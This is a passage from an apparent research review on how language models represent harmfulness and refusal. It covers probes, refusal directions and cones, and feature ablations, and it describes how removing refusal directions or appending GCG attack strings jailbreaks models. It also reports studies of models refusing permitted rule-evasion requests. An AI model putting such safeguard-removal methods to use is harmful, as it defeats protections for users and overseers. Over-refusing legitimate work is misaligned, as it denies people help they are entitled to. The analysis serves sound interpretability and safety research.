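A shared baseline also adds spurious similarity. An average over 10 prompts has some random error, and subtracting the same average from every category puts that error into every direction. Even if the harmful prompts didn't differ from the harmless ones at all, two directions computed this way from equally large sets would have a cosine of around 0.5. Shah and colleagues trained probes instead of subtracting averages, but probes that share harmless examples have the same weakness.

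This kind of error can't account for the whole result. With a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, the first axis would hold only about 51% of the total, far short of 95%. Something consistent separates the CatQA prompts from the Alpaca instructions, but it could be harm or any other difference between the two collections.

### Whether probes read meaning or wording

Some of these differences are trivial. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every prompt from AdvBench, one of the standard sets of harmful prompts, ended in a punctuation mark, while almost none of the harmless Alpaca instructions did. Final punctuation alone therefore separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99. In the prompts that Chang and colleagues used, the harmless ones ended in punctuation more often. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before computing any directions.

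Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that harm probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the same data, so the probes' high accuracy is not evidence that they detect more than surface patterns.

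The probes did much worse on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was trained with questions from ForbiddenQuestions as harmful examples and Alpaca instructions as harmless ones. It classified only 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts as harmful, while random guessing would have labeled half of them correctly. This is probably because AdvBench consists of commands, as Alpaca does, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from commands.

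Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same requests in a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts with alarming words from the XSTest test set.

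These results show what a probe learns when an easy cue is available, which is different from what the model represents. Training a probe to detect harm, rather than to tell "bomb" from "bread", requires examples in which the harm changes but the alarming words do not. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts in this way, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on these pairs in four base models, which have had no safety training. The probes learned from seven groups of prompts and were tested on an eighth, whose alarming words did not appear in the training prompts. Their AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. The probes must have detected something in the activations beyond the choice of words, and it was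 there before any training to refuse.

The advantage shrank on a second test with prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, where the probes beat the text classifier by 0.03 to 0.20. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. Tsatsos concludes that the probes only partly detect harm itself, as opposed to the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be labeling errors.

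Broader training data seems to help classifiers transfer to new datasets. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained safety classifiers on WildGuardMix, a large and varied collection, and found they transferred fairly well to three new datasets. They still raised many false alarms. On a dataset where about 7% of the messages were toxic, the linear probe caught 79% of the toxic messages, but only a third of the messages it flagged were toxic.

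Llorente-Saguer's directions transferred even better. In 12 small models, directions computed from AdvBench and Alpaca separated two other sets of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with an average AUC of about 0.96, and from the safe half of XSTest with an AUC of 0.975 or more. However, the harmful and harmless prompts in those comparisons came from different collections, so differences in style could have contributed to the separation.

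Llorente-Saguer warns against treating a direction that detects harm in many datasets as the model's harm direction. Llorente-Saguer summarized the same activations in two ways, by taking the largest value across the prompt's tokens and by reading only the last template token. At the same layer, the two resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.3). Both detected harm well, even when each was applied to activations summarized in the other way. A low cosine between a fraud direction and a malware direction may therefore reflect the method as much as a difference in how the model represents fraud and malware.

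### How much similarity to expect by chance

A cosine also means different things at different tokens. Random directions are close to right angles in the full activation space, but activations at a given token don't spread evenly over its thousands of dimensions. One way of counting the dimensions they effectively use is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

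where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If the variance is equal along ten axes and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10.

At the decision token, Reblitz-Richardson measured participation ratios (the effective number of dimensions) of 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B. At tokens within the request, the ratios at the same layers were above 33 in the three models with published figures. With so few dimensions at the decision token, even unrelated directions overlap considerably. Chance alone would rarely produce a cosine above 0.41 in OLMo, 0.42 in Qwen or 0.51 in Llama.

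The space is narrower at the decision token than at the last instruction token, so a cosine of 0.4 between two category directions would be unremarkable at the decision token but could reflect a substantial shared component at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues propose that refusal varies less between categories than harmfulness does, but they measure refusal at the decision token, so some of its greater uniformity could come from the narrower space there.

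Low similarity can also be an accident, because directions estimated from few or varied prompts contain random error, which pushes the cosine between them towards zero. Matched pairs make this worse, because they cancel most of what the prompts have in common and leave a smaller signal. Researchers can check for this by splitting the prompts for one category in half, computing a direction from each half and seeing whether the two agree.

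Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, did this for two risks in AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The risks were harmful content and unsafe tool use, where nothing in the conversation looks harmful but the action is unsafe in its context. For harmful content, they compared pairs of records with the same scenario and tools, one harmful and one safe. For tool use, the paired records were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called, which was missing some information in the unsafe version.

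The cosine between the directions for the two risks was near zero through most layers of both a Qwen and a Llama model. Directions computed from separate halves of the data for the same risk reached a cosine of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so random error can't explain the low cosine between risks. Each direction was also worse at picking out the unsafe record for the other risk than for its own.

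This is good evidence that a model can represent two kinds of risk along unrelated directions, but it is less clear that both are kinds of harm. The tool-use direction might represent an incomplete tool description, which is a reason for caution but not a harm in itself. Jiao and Anderson found that the direction didn't respond when they cut information from a tool that the agent never called. This rules out a general detector of missing text, but the direction could still detect missing information about tools the agent does call.

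### Matched pairs for eleven categories of harm

Park and colleagues applied matched pairs to the categories that Shah and colleagues had compared with a shared baseline, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of CatQA's 11 broad categories, they used 100 pairs of prompts, 20 from each of the category's five subcategories. They obtained the general harm direction from another 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all the categories. They read every direction at the last instruction token, then subtracted the general part from each category's direction to get the category residuals.

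In the published examples, both prompts in each pair end in the same punctuation mark, which suggests that final tokens are not a problem here. But tone is a problem in some categories. The malware example contrasts a program that deletes files with one that backs them up, while the hate example contrasts a post calling an ethnic group subhuman with one celebrating its contributions, so the hate prompts differ in hostility as well as in harm.

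Park and colleagues then added each residual to harmless requests and ran the reply-inversion test, in which the model answers "Certainly" if it judges a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For some categories, the answers shifted away from "No". This should not happen if the general direction held everything the model represents about harm, because the residuals would then contain only each category's subject matter. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence raised harm judgements the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none.

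Within each model, Park and colleagues scaled every residual to the same length before adding it. The residuals that had no effect therefore serve as a control, since adding a vector of that length evidently doesn't produce "Certainly" by itself. But the scaling also gives a residual that is a tiny part of its category's direction the same weight as one that is a large part. The experiment therefore shows what the residuals do when amplified, but not how much of each category's direction is shared.

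They also counted how often each residual made the models refuse harmless requests. To compare models, they ranked the 11 categories by the size of the effect and computed the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order:

| Models compared | Ranking by harm judgements | Ranking by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

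Three companies trained these models separately, yet the residuals that carry information about harm come from nearly the same categories in each model. The residuals that lead to refusal differ more between models. This may be because models learn what is harmful from similar text but learn when to refuse from each company's own safety training.

Within a model, residuals that raise harm judgements more also tend to cause more refusals, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.94, but there are exceptions. In Qwen, the hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases, while the illegal-activity residual raised them by only 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1%. This supports the separation of harmfulness from refusal, although the difference in refusals is only about one versus seven in roughly 100 prompts. The hate result is more striking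 because the model labelled dozens of harmless requests potentially harmful and still answered nearly all of them.

The way the general direction is built may explain why malware and fraud have weak residuals despite being plainly harmful. The direction is close to an average over the 11 categories, and several of them (illegal activity, malware, economic harm, fraud and privacy violation) involve helping someone commit a crime. An average dominated by those categories would capture most of the harm in malware and fraud, leaving little for their residuals. Hate and adult content concern offensive text more than criminal assistance, so more of what makes them harmful would be left over. If so, the strong residuals could be a sign of two or three broad kinds of harm, with the general direction closer to one of them.

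The general and specific parts aren't fully separate. When Park and colleagues added a residual at a layer where it was at right angles to general harm, it usually still moved later activations towards general harm. Most residuals did this more strongly than random directions that were also at right angles to general harm. The effect was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers.

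This is possible because each layer computes something new from the activation it receives. If $f_\ell$ is what a layer adds to the residual stream, then a small push $\tilde{v}_c$ changes the next activation by about

$$\Delta h_{\ell+1} \approx \tilde{v}_c + J_\ell\,\tilde{v}_c$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ records how the layer's addition responds to changes in its input. The push itself has no component along general harm, but $J_\ell\,\tilde{v}_c$ can have one. A layer might, for example, respond to signs of racial abuse by adding a more general signal that the request is harmful.

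The pushes were large, up to 60% of the length of the activation, so the model may not do this to the same extent in normal use. Smaller pushes had a weaker effect in the same direction. If the effect is real, whether a model has one representation of harm or several depends partly on the layer, because specific signals in one layer feed a more general signal in the next. Deleting the general direction at one layer might then not remove it permanently, because later layers could rebuild it from what remains.

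### Harm as a parent concept

A general direction with specific parts at right angles to it is also what one theory predicts for any concept that has subtypes. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proved that, under their assumptions, the vector for a broad concept is orthogonal to the difference between a narrower concept and the broad one. For animals and mammals,

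$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \perp \left(\bar{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\right)$$

Changing "animal" to "mammal" should add information without changing how much the model treats the thing as an animal. Choe and colleagues tested this prediction in Gemma and Llama 3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar figures. A broad concept and a narrow one under it had an average cosine of about 0.72, and their difference was roughly orthogonal to the broad concept. For two narrow concepts under the same broad one, such as dog and cat under mammal, these differences had a cosine of about −0.30. If harm works like other concepts, we should expect a shared core with category-specific parts, which wouldn't require any special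 mechanism for safety.

But this kind of orthogonality is easy to produce by accident. The forum post *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language* repeated the analysis with emotions and with lists of unrelated words, and found the same pattern for "categories" made of toasters, penguins and submarines. One of the researchers behind the theorem replied that part of the pattern does arise because the words used to compute the narrow concept are also used to compute the broad one. When the researchers computed the two concepts from separate words, the orthogonality disappeared for shuffled words and remained for real hierarchies.

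*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduced the hierarchical pattern with a model fitted only to how often words appear together. Even if the pattern is real, it may come from word co-occurrence, so it doesn't show that a language model has a mechanism for handling hierarchies. The original method also covers only single-token concepts, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, whereas harm directions come from whole requests.

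The results on category residuals can't test the theory, because Park and colleagues made the residuals orthogonal to general harm by subtracting the overlap. Using the plain difference between a category and general harm wouldn't be a fair test either. If the general direction $v_g$ is the average of the 11 category directions $v_c$, then

$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{c}\,(v_c - v_g)\cdot v_g = 0$$

whatever the directions are, so the differences are orthogonal to general harm on average even for meaningless categories. A fair test would compute general harm from ten categories and check whether the eleventh contains that direction at full strength, with its own part at right angles. Matched prompts would be essential, since a shared baseline could make an unrelated category pass.

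## Experiments on different reasons for refusing, from harm to policy and inability

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make sarin may also decline to transcribe a recording it can't hear, reveal its confidential instructions, or answer a question that breaks off halfway. Only the refusal about sarin has much to do with harm. If one direction controls all four refusals, it probably represents refusal in general, and removing it tells us little about how the model represents harm. If the directions differ by reason, comparing them may show which reasons the model represents separately.

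### Searching for more than one refusal direction

A difference in means gives one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would work equally well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by optimization. They began with a random vector and adjusted it step by step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

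Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}}$ is small when removing the vector makes the model answer harmful requests, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}}$ is small when adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$ is small when removing it leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged. Each $\lambda$ weights its term. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, removing the optimized directions stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference in means. It also lowered the models' scores less on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

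They then extended the search from single directions to cones. Take $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another. The cone contains every mixture of them with no negative weights:

$$\left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i b_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0 \right\}$$

leaving out the zero vector. The weights can't be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction suppresses refusal. The goal was a cone in which every direction controls refusal, so Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and tested what happened when they removed each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

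Five dimensions do not imply five reasons for refusing, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimized every direction on the same harmful requests and the same target replies. They had generated those replies with the help of the ordinary difference in means. The training objective did not reward separating weapons from hate speech, or harm from policy.

There is some evidence that the directions do different things. For each harmful request, the researchers tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept whichever worked best. With few tries, this produced more harmful answers than sampling the same number of replies with a single direction. With many tries, random variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

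### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

Wollschläger and colleagues also found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute new information from the altered activations.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Let $h_\ell$ be the normal activation at layer $\ell$, and let $h_\ell^{-v}$ be the activation when the researchers remove $v$ throughout the model. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

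$$\cos(h_\ell, u) = \cos(h_\ell^{-v}, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(h_\ell^{-u}, v)$$

In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations. The researchers added a penalty for breaking this condition and searched again. They found several directions that nearly met it and still controlled refusal, although each was less effective than the last.

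In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not bring a similar improvement. This suggests that the independent directions are not just copies of one signal.

A search through thousands of dimensions could still find directions that the model never uses in practice. To test this, the researchers used GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a request, to find strings that suppress one of the independent directions. The strings suppressed it, which shows that text can affect this direction, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the search also favored strings that made the model begin its reply by agreeing to help, so suppressing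 the direction may not be what caused the jailbreaks.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All the requests that Wollschläger and colleagues wanted the model to refuse were harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some concern crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics or professional advice. Others concern requests that treat the model as a person, need abilities it lacks, or are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. One kind covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

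For each kind of request, they subtracted the average activation on 32 ordinary requests from the average on 32 requests of that kind. In Gemma, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, while those for a broad set of unsafe requests and for the incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for inability and unclear requests. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines above 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences.

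The moderate cosines are poor evidence of a shared refusal signal. Joad and colleagues took these readings just before the reply begins, where even unrelated directions can reach cosines of 0.4 or 0.5 in some models. Ten of the eleven directions also share a pool of ordinary requests, which raises their similarity. The low cosines are more informative because both effects push cosines up.

The low cosines could still come from differences between the requests rather than between the refusals. Joad and colleagues checked the subject matter and found that every kind of refusal covered many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction. When they rewrote unsafe requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the rebuilt direction raised refusals citing inability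 from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three raised the intended kind of refusal by only 4 to 7 out of 50, and two slightly lowered it. The claim that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing therefore depends heavily on one of six tests.

Another comparison suggests that the usual refusal direction represents much more than refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a new direction from the difference between harmless prompts labelled as refused and harmless prompts labelled as answered. If the usual direction represented the decision to refuse, whatever the reason, the two directions should be similar. Their cosine was only about 0.10, although it rose to 0.39 when the comparison used XSTest. Random error is not the main cause of the low similarity, because repeated estimates of the new direction had a cosine of 0.77 with one another. The result fits poorly with Zhao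 and colleagues' finding that activations at the decision token group by refusal rather than harm.

### Adding and removing the directions

When Joad and colleagues added any of the 11 directions strongly enough, Gemma refused at least 92% of the test prompts, including those it should have answered. They conclude that the directions work as a single control, but refusal rates can't differ much between directions when the model refuses nearly everything. At about a third of that strength, the safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse 56 to 82% of harmless prompts, while the directions for inability and unclear requests made it refuse 38 to 40%. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on the refusal rate even at full strength.

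The overlap between directions doesn't fully explain why they all cause refusals. In Gemma, pushing the activations 100 units along the direction for incomplete requests made the model refuse roughly 90% of harmless prompts, though this moves them only about 13 units along the broad safety direction. Pushing along the safety direction itself made the model refuse 25% of harmless prompts at 10 units and 59% at 30 units, so the direction for incomplete requests must cause refusals partly in some other way.

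The wording of the replies suggests what that route is. With the direction for incomplete requests, a typical reply to a question about stealing money from an old woman was that the model couldn't understand the question. The classifier that Joad and colleagues used often counts such replies as refusals. With the direction for unsupported requests, the model said it couldn't steal because it had no body. All the refusals in a sample of 25 from Gemma cited inability with this direction. In the other models, the wording matched the direction less closely. When the researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Llama and Qwen most often gave safety reasons.

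Removing a direction is a better test of whether refusals depend on it. Joad and colleagues removed a single direction computed from unsafe requests and measured how many requests of each kind the models still refused:

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Safety concerns, from another collection | 15% | 43% | 17% |
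| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Most of the figures for inability and unclear requests lie between about 30 and 50%, so some of these refusals don't depend on the safety direction. But Gemma originally refused every request in these tests, so removing the safety direction eliminated more than half of its non-safety refusals, which is evidence of a shared component. The researchers reused the same requests for Llama and Qwen without selecting ones that those models refused, so the figures don't show how far refusals fell in either model. Llama's 43% for one set of safety requests also doesn't fit a clean division between safety and other reasons for refusing.

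Joad and colleagues also removed the 11 directions one at a time and tested the effect of each removal on a pool of all kinds of request. In Gemma, removing any one direction stopped at most about 14% of refusals. This does not clearly show separate mechanisms, because removing the direction for hate speech stopped fewer than 1% of refusals even within the safety and policy group. Its failure on other kinds of request is therefore uninformative. The choice of prompts seems to matter more than the kind of refusal. One sample of unsafe prompts gave a direction whose removal stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals, and a filtered sample from the same collection gave one whose removal stopped 76%.

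Their main evidence for a shared component is also inconsistent. The main results report that a direction mixed evenly from all 11 kinds stops 70 to 87% of refusals across the three models. In the appendix, the evenly mixed directions average only 27 to 46%, and the higher figures are listed under directions made in other ways, one of which uses prompts from only a single collection of safety prompts.

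### Features shared between kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the parts that make up these directions. They scored each feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of prompts on which the feature is active. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features with the highest scores, out of 16,384. In Gemma, any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features. They describe this as a shared core of refusal features plus a tail of features for particular subjects and styles, such as audio transcription or harassment.

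The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports 878 to 893 features common to all 11 lists but far fewer shared by some pairs of lists, even though any feature common to all the lists must be shared by every pair. The lists are also very long, given that the autoencoder uses only about 91 features per token at the layer where a figure is available. Many entries may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, which could make the lists overlap more than the important features do.

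The features' labels don't establish what the core represents. GPT-4 labelled one feature as harmful public messages when given examples from all the data, but as requests for unsupported media when given only examples of requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to both, or the label may depend on which examples GPT-4 was given.

Steering with an average of the top ten features for each kind of refusal made Gemma and Llama refuse more, and random features had a much weaker effect. This shows that the top features can cause refusals, but it doesn't show how many of them the different kinds of refusal share.

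### Removing one kind of refusal at a time

A smaller experiment in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) separated two kinds of refusal more cleanly. It compared harmful requests with questions about Gemma's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" Refusing these questions is almost purely a matter of policy, since answering them would rarely hurt anyone. For each kind of request, Khindkar and Povarova trained a linear classifier to distinguish it from ordinary factual questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

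They then used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the 250 features most associated with each kind of request. Before this, Gemma refused every request of both kinds.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harm | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with the model's instructions | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect. However, the loss of refusals to questions about instructions is smaller than it looks, because Gemma often deflected instead, avoiding the question without saying no. On a second measure that counted the two separately, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%, so Gemma still avoided answering most of the questions.

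The harm direction also changed how Gemma refused. Khindkar and Povarova added this direction, computed as a difference in means, while Gemma responded to questions about its instructions. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases associated with harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma's refusals began to give possible harm to others as a reason for withholding its instructions. The list of phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm. Adding the direction for questions about instructions while Gemma responded to harmful requests changed its wording much less.

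Because both classifiers used the same ordinary questions as a baseline, Khindkar and Povarova also trained a classifier to distinguish harmful requests directly from questions about instructions. It separated them perfectly on held-out prompts, with ordinary questions about halfway between, which shows that the difference doesn't come from the shared baseline. But the two sets of prompts differ so obviously in subject that a classifier could separate them even if the model had only one way of refusing. The selective loss of refusals is better evidence that the model has more than one.

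Khindkar and Povarova used very small samples, fitting each direction to 10 prompts of each kind and testing the removals on about 20. Small samples can give very misleading results. In Frank's (2026) study of political censorship, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, the cosine between one model's safety and political directions fell from 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. The cosine of 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B could therefore change considerably with more prompts. Khindkar and Povarova found a similar cosine in a smaller Gemma model, but they used the same prompts.

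### Requests that break a rule but harm nobody

Both developers' rules and the rules that users want to get around cover more than harm. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish bad rules from good ones. They generated 1,290 requests for help evading rules made by governments, employers, landlords and other authorities. Some of the rules were fair. Others were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or warranted an exception in the case described.

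Across 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the models refused or deflected 75.4% of requests to evade rules that didn't deserve compliance. The rate was 59.6% in the cases that required no independently dangerous knowledge. The models helped with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so they didn't treat all rules alike.

The models often recognized the problem with the rule. An automated judge classified more than half of the refusals as discussing whether the rule deserved compliance, though human reviewers found that it overcounted. A model seems able to recognize a good reason to break a rule and still refuse.

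Pattison and colleagues studied only the models' replies, which aren't enough to show that the models have a policy concept separate from harm. Some of the requests may have been harmful, since evading an unjust rule can expose someone to punishment, and a request can be harmful without involving dangerous technical knowledge. A model with a single, overly broad concept of harm could also treat most rule-breaking as harmful.

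Experiments on models' internals have produced different results for different rules. Professional advice looks much like harm, which is not surprising because bad medical or legal advice can hurt people. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues' direction for advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction for crime, and removing the safety direction stopped nearly all refusals to give advice. Questions about the model's instructions looked more separate from harm in Khindkar and Povarova's experiment.

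Political censorship is another test, because discussing a historical event may be harmless but still break a developer's or government's rules. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as refusal motivated by political sensitivity rather than safety. Political refusals can be hard to recognize because some Chinese models reply to sensitive questions with government-approved statements instead of declining to answer.

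García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, counted such replies as refusals. They tried to remove political refusals from Qwen models without affecting safety. In an 80-billion-parameter model, their best method cut political refusals from 92% to 24%, while the model continued to refuse 99 of 100 harmful requests. This is strong evidence that at least one model can lose most of its political refusals and keep its safety refusals.

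Political and safety refusals were harder to separate in two models with 4 billion parameters, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent different refusals in more similar ways. But the separation also depended on the method. In the 80-billion-parameter model, a plain difference in means cut political refusals to 33% but also cut safety refusals to 81%. Small models might separate the two kinds of refusal in ways that the experiments did not detect.

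Frank compared the political and safety directions in five models. The political direction came from questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet, paired with similar questions about other places, and the safety direction came from harmful and harmless requests. In four models, the cosine between the two directions was near zero at almost every layer. The exception was GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, where the cosine was 0.93 in an early layer. It fell to 0.16 with a broader set of political questions.

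The near-zero cosines show that models represent political sensitivity and harm differently, but they don't show that the models have two mechanisms for refusing. Yi-1.5-9B, one of the four models, had a political direction even though it never refused the political questions in English and rarely did so in Chinese.

Removing the directions from Qwen3-8B came closer to testing refusal. After Frank removed the political direction, the model stopped refusing political questions but often answered falsely, for example by replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. After Frank removed the safety direction, 35% of replies were still refusals and another 23% were evasive. The political refusals seem to depend on more than the safety direction, but Frank computed that direction from only eight pairs of prompts for this test.

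Even political censorship may not be one category. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) tested a model on 120 political prompts in 15 categories and got only nine refusals at the normal setting. Eight of the nine were about Tiananmen, the only category the model consistently refused. A general representation of political sensitivity would not by itself explain this pattern, so training must also have taught the model which sensitive topics to refuse.

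### Separate reasons and a shared refusal

The results seem to conflict because adding almost any refusal direction causes refusals of every kind, whereas removing one can leave other kinds in place. Both can be true if several reasons feed into one decision. Suppose a model refuses when

$$w_{\text{harm}}\,a_{\text{harm}} + w_{\text{policy}}\,a_{\text{policy}} + w_{\text{inability}}\,a_{\text{inability}} > \theta$$

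where each $a$ is the strength of a reason, each $w$ is the weight it carries, and $\theta$ is the threshold for refusing. Raising any one of the three enough will make the model refuse a cake recipe. Setting $a_{\text{harm}}$ to zero will stop it refusing to help with a bomb, but it will still decline to transcribe a recording. If information about the reason also reaches the later layers, it can shape the wording of the refusal.

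Frank describes a similar sequence, in which a model detects a property of the request, selects a response and then writes it. On this account, most of the experiments are compatible because they measure different stages. Frank's near-zero cosines mostly concern detection, Joad and colleagues' strong steering affects the final decision, and Khindkar and Povarova's changes in wording affect how the model expresses that decision. The cones are also consistent with this account, since there may be many ways to push a model over one threshold.

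Khindkar and Povarova instead favour two separate refusal mechanisms. When they removed features at three depths in Gemma, removing those for questions about instructions had some effect by layer 9, while removing those for harm had almost none until layer 20. But two detectors that feed one decision could also work at different depths. At layer 31, removing the harm features also weakened refusals to questions about instructions, which is easier to explain if the two kinds of refusal share a late stage. In the smaller Gemma model, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose from 0.28 to 0.39 over the middle and later layers, a slight sign of convergence.

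A single weighted sum is still too simple. It doesn't explain why removing a safety direction stopped more than half of Gemma's refusals to requests with no safety problem, unless that direction also contains part of the shared decision. It also doesn't explain why the directions for refusing harmless and harmful requests differed so much in Gemma just before the reply. If there is a shared decision, it may form after the layer that Joad and colleagues examined, or it may take up only a small part of the activation there. Testing this would require following refusals with different causes through the same model, layer by layer, with enough matched prompts to tell whether their directions converge.

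## Comparisons of harmfulness with toxicity, dangerous subject matter and moral wrongness

The prompts that researchers use to find harm and refusal directions are harmful, but most also mention dangerous things and describe acts that are wrong, and some contain abusive language. A direction computed from them could represent any of these properties. To tell the properties apart, researchers need examples that differ in one and match in the others, such as an insult that contains no dangerous information, or a question about malware from someone trying to remove it.

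### Toxicity

The best-known experiment on toxicity used a model that had never learned to refuse anything. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small early model that simply continues whatever text it is given. They trained a linear probe on more than half a million online comments, each labelled toxic or not, and then looked for parts of the model that push in the same direction as the probe. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each of its neurons:

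$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i(h)\, v_i$$

The vector $v_i$ is part of the model's weights, and $m_i(h)$ measures how active neuron $i$ is on the current input. Lee and colleagues took the 128 vectors most similar to the probe and checked which words each one makes more likely. One promoted swear words, another words like "delusional" and "arrogant", and a third sexual terms.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21. But the toxic vectors hardly changed, with cosines above 0.99 between the vectors before and after training. Small changes throughout the model had shifted its activations, which made the toxic neurons less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the model's ability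 to produce abuse without erasing it. They could bring the abuse back by reactivating the vectors.

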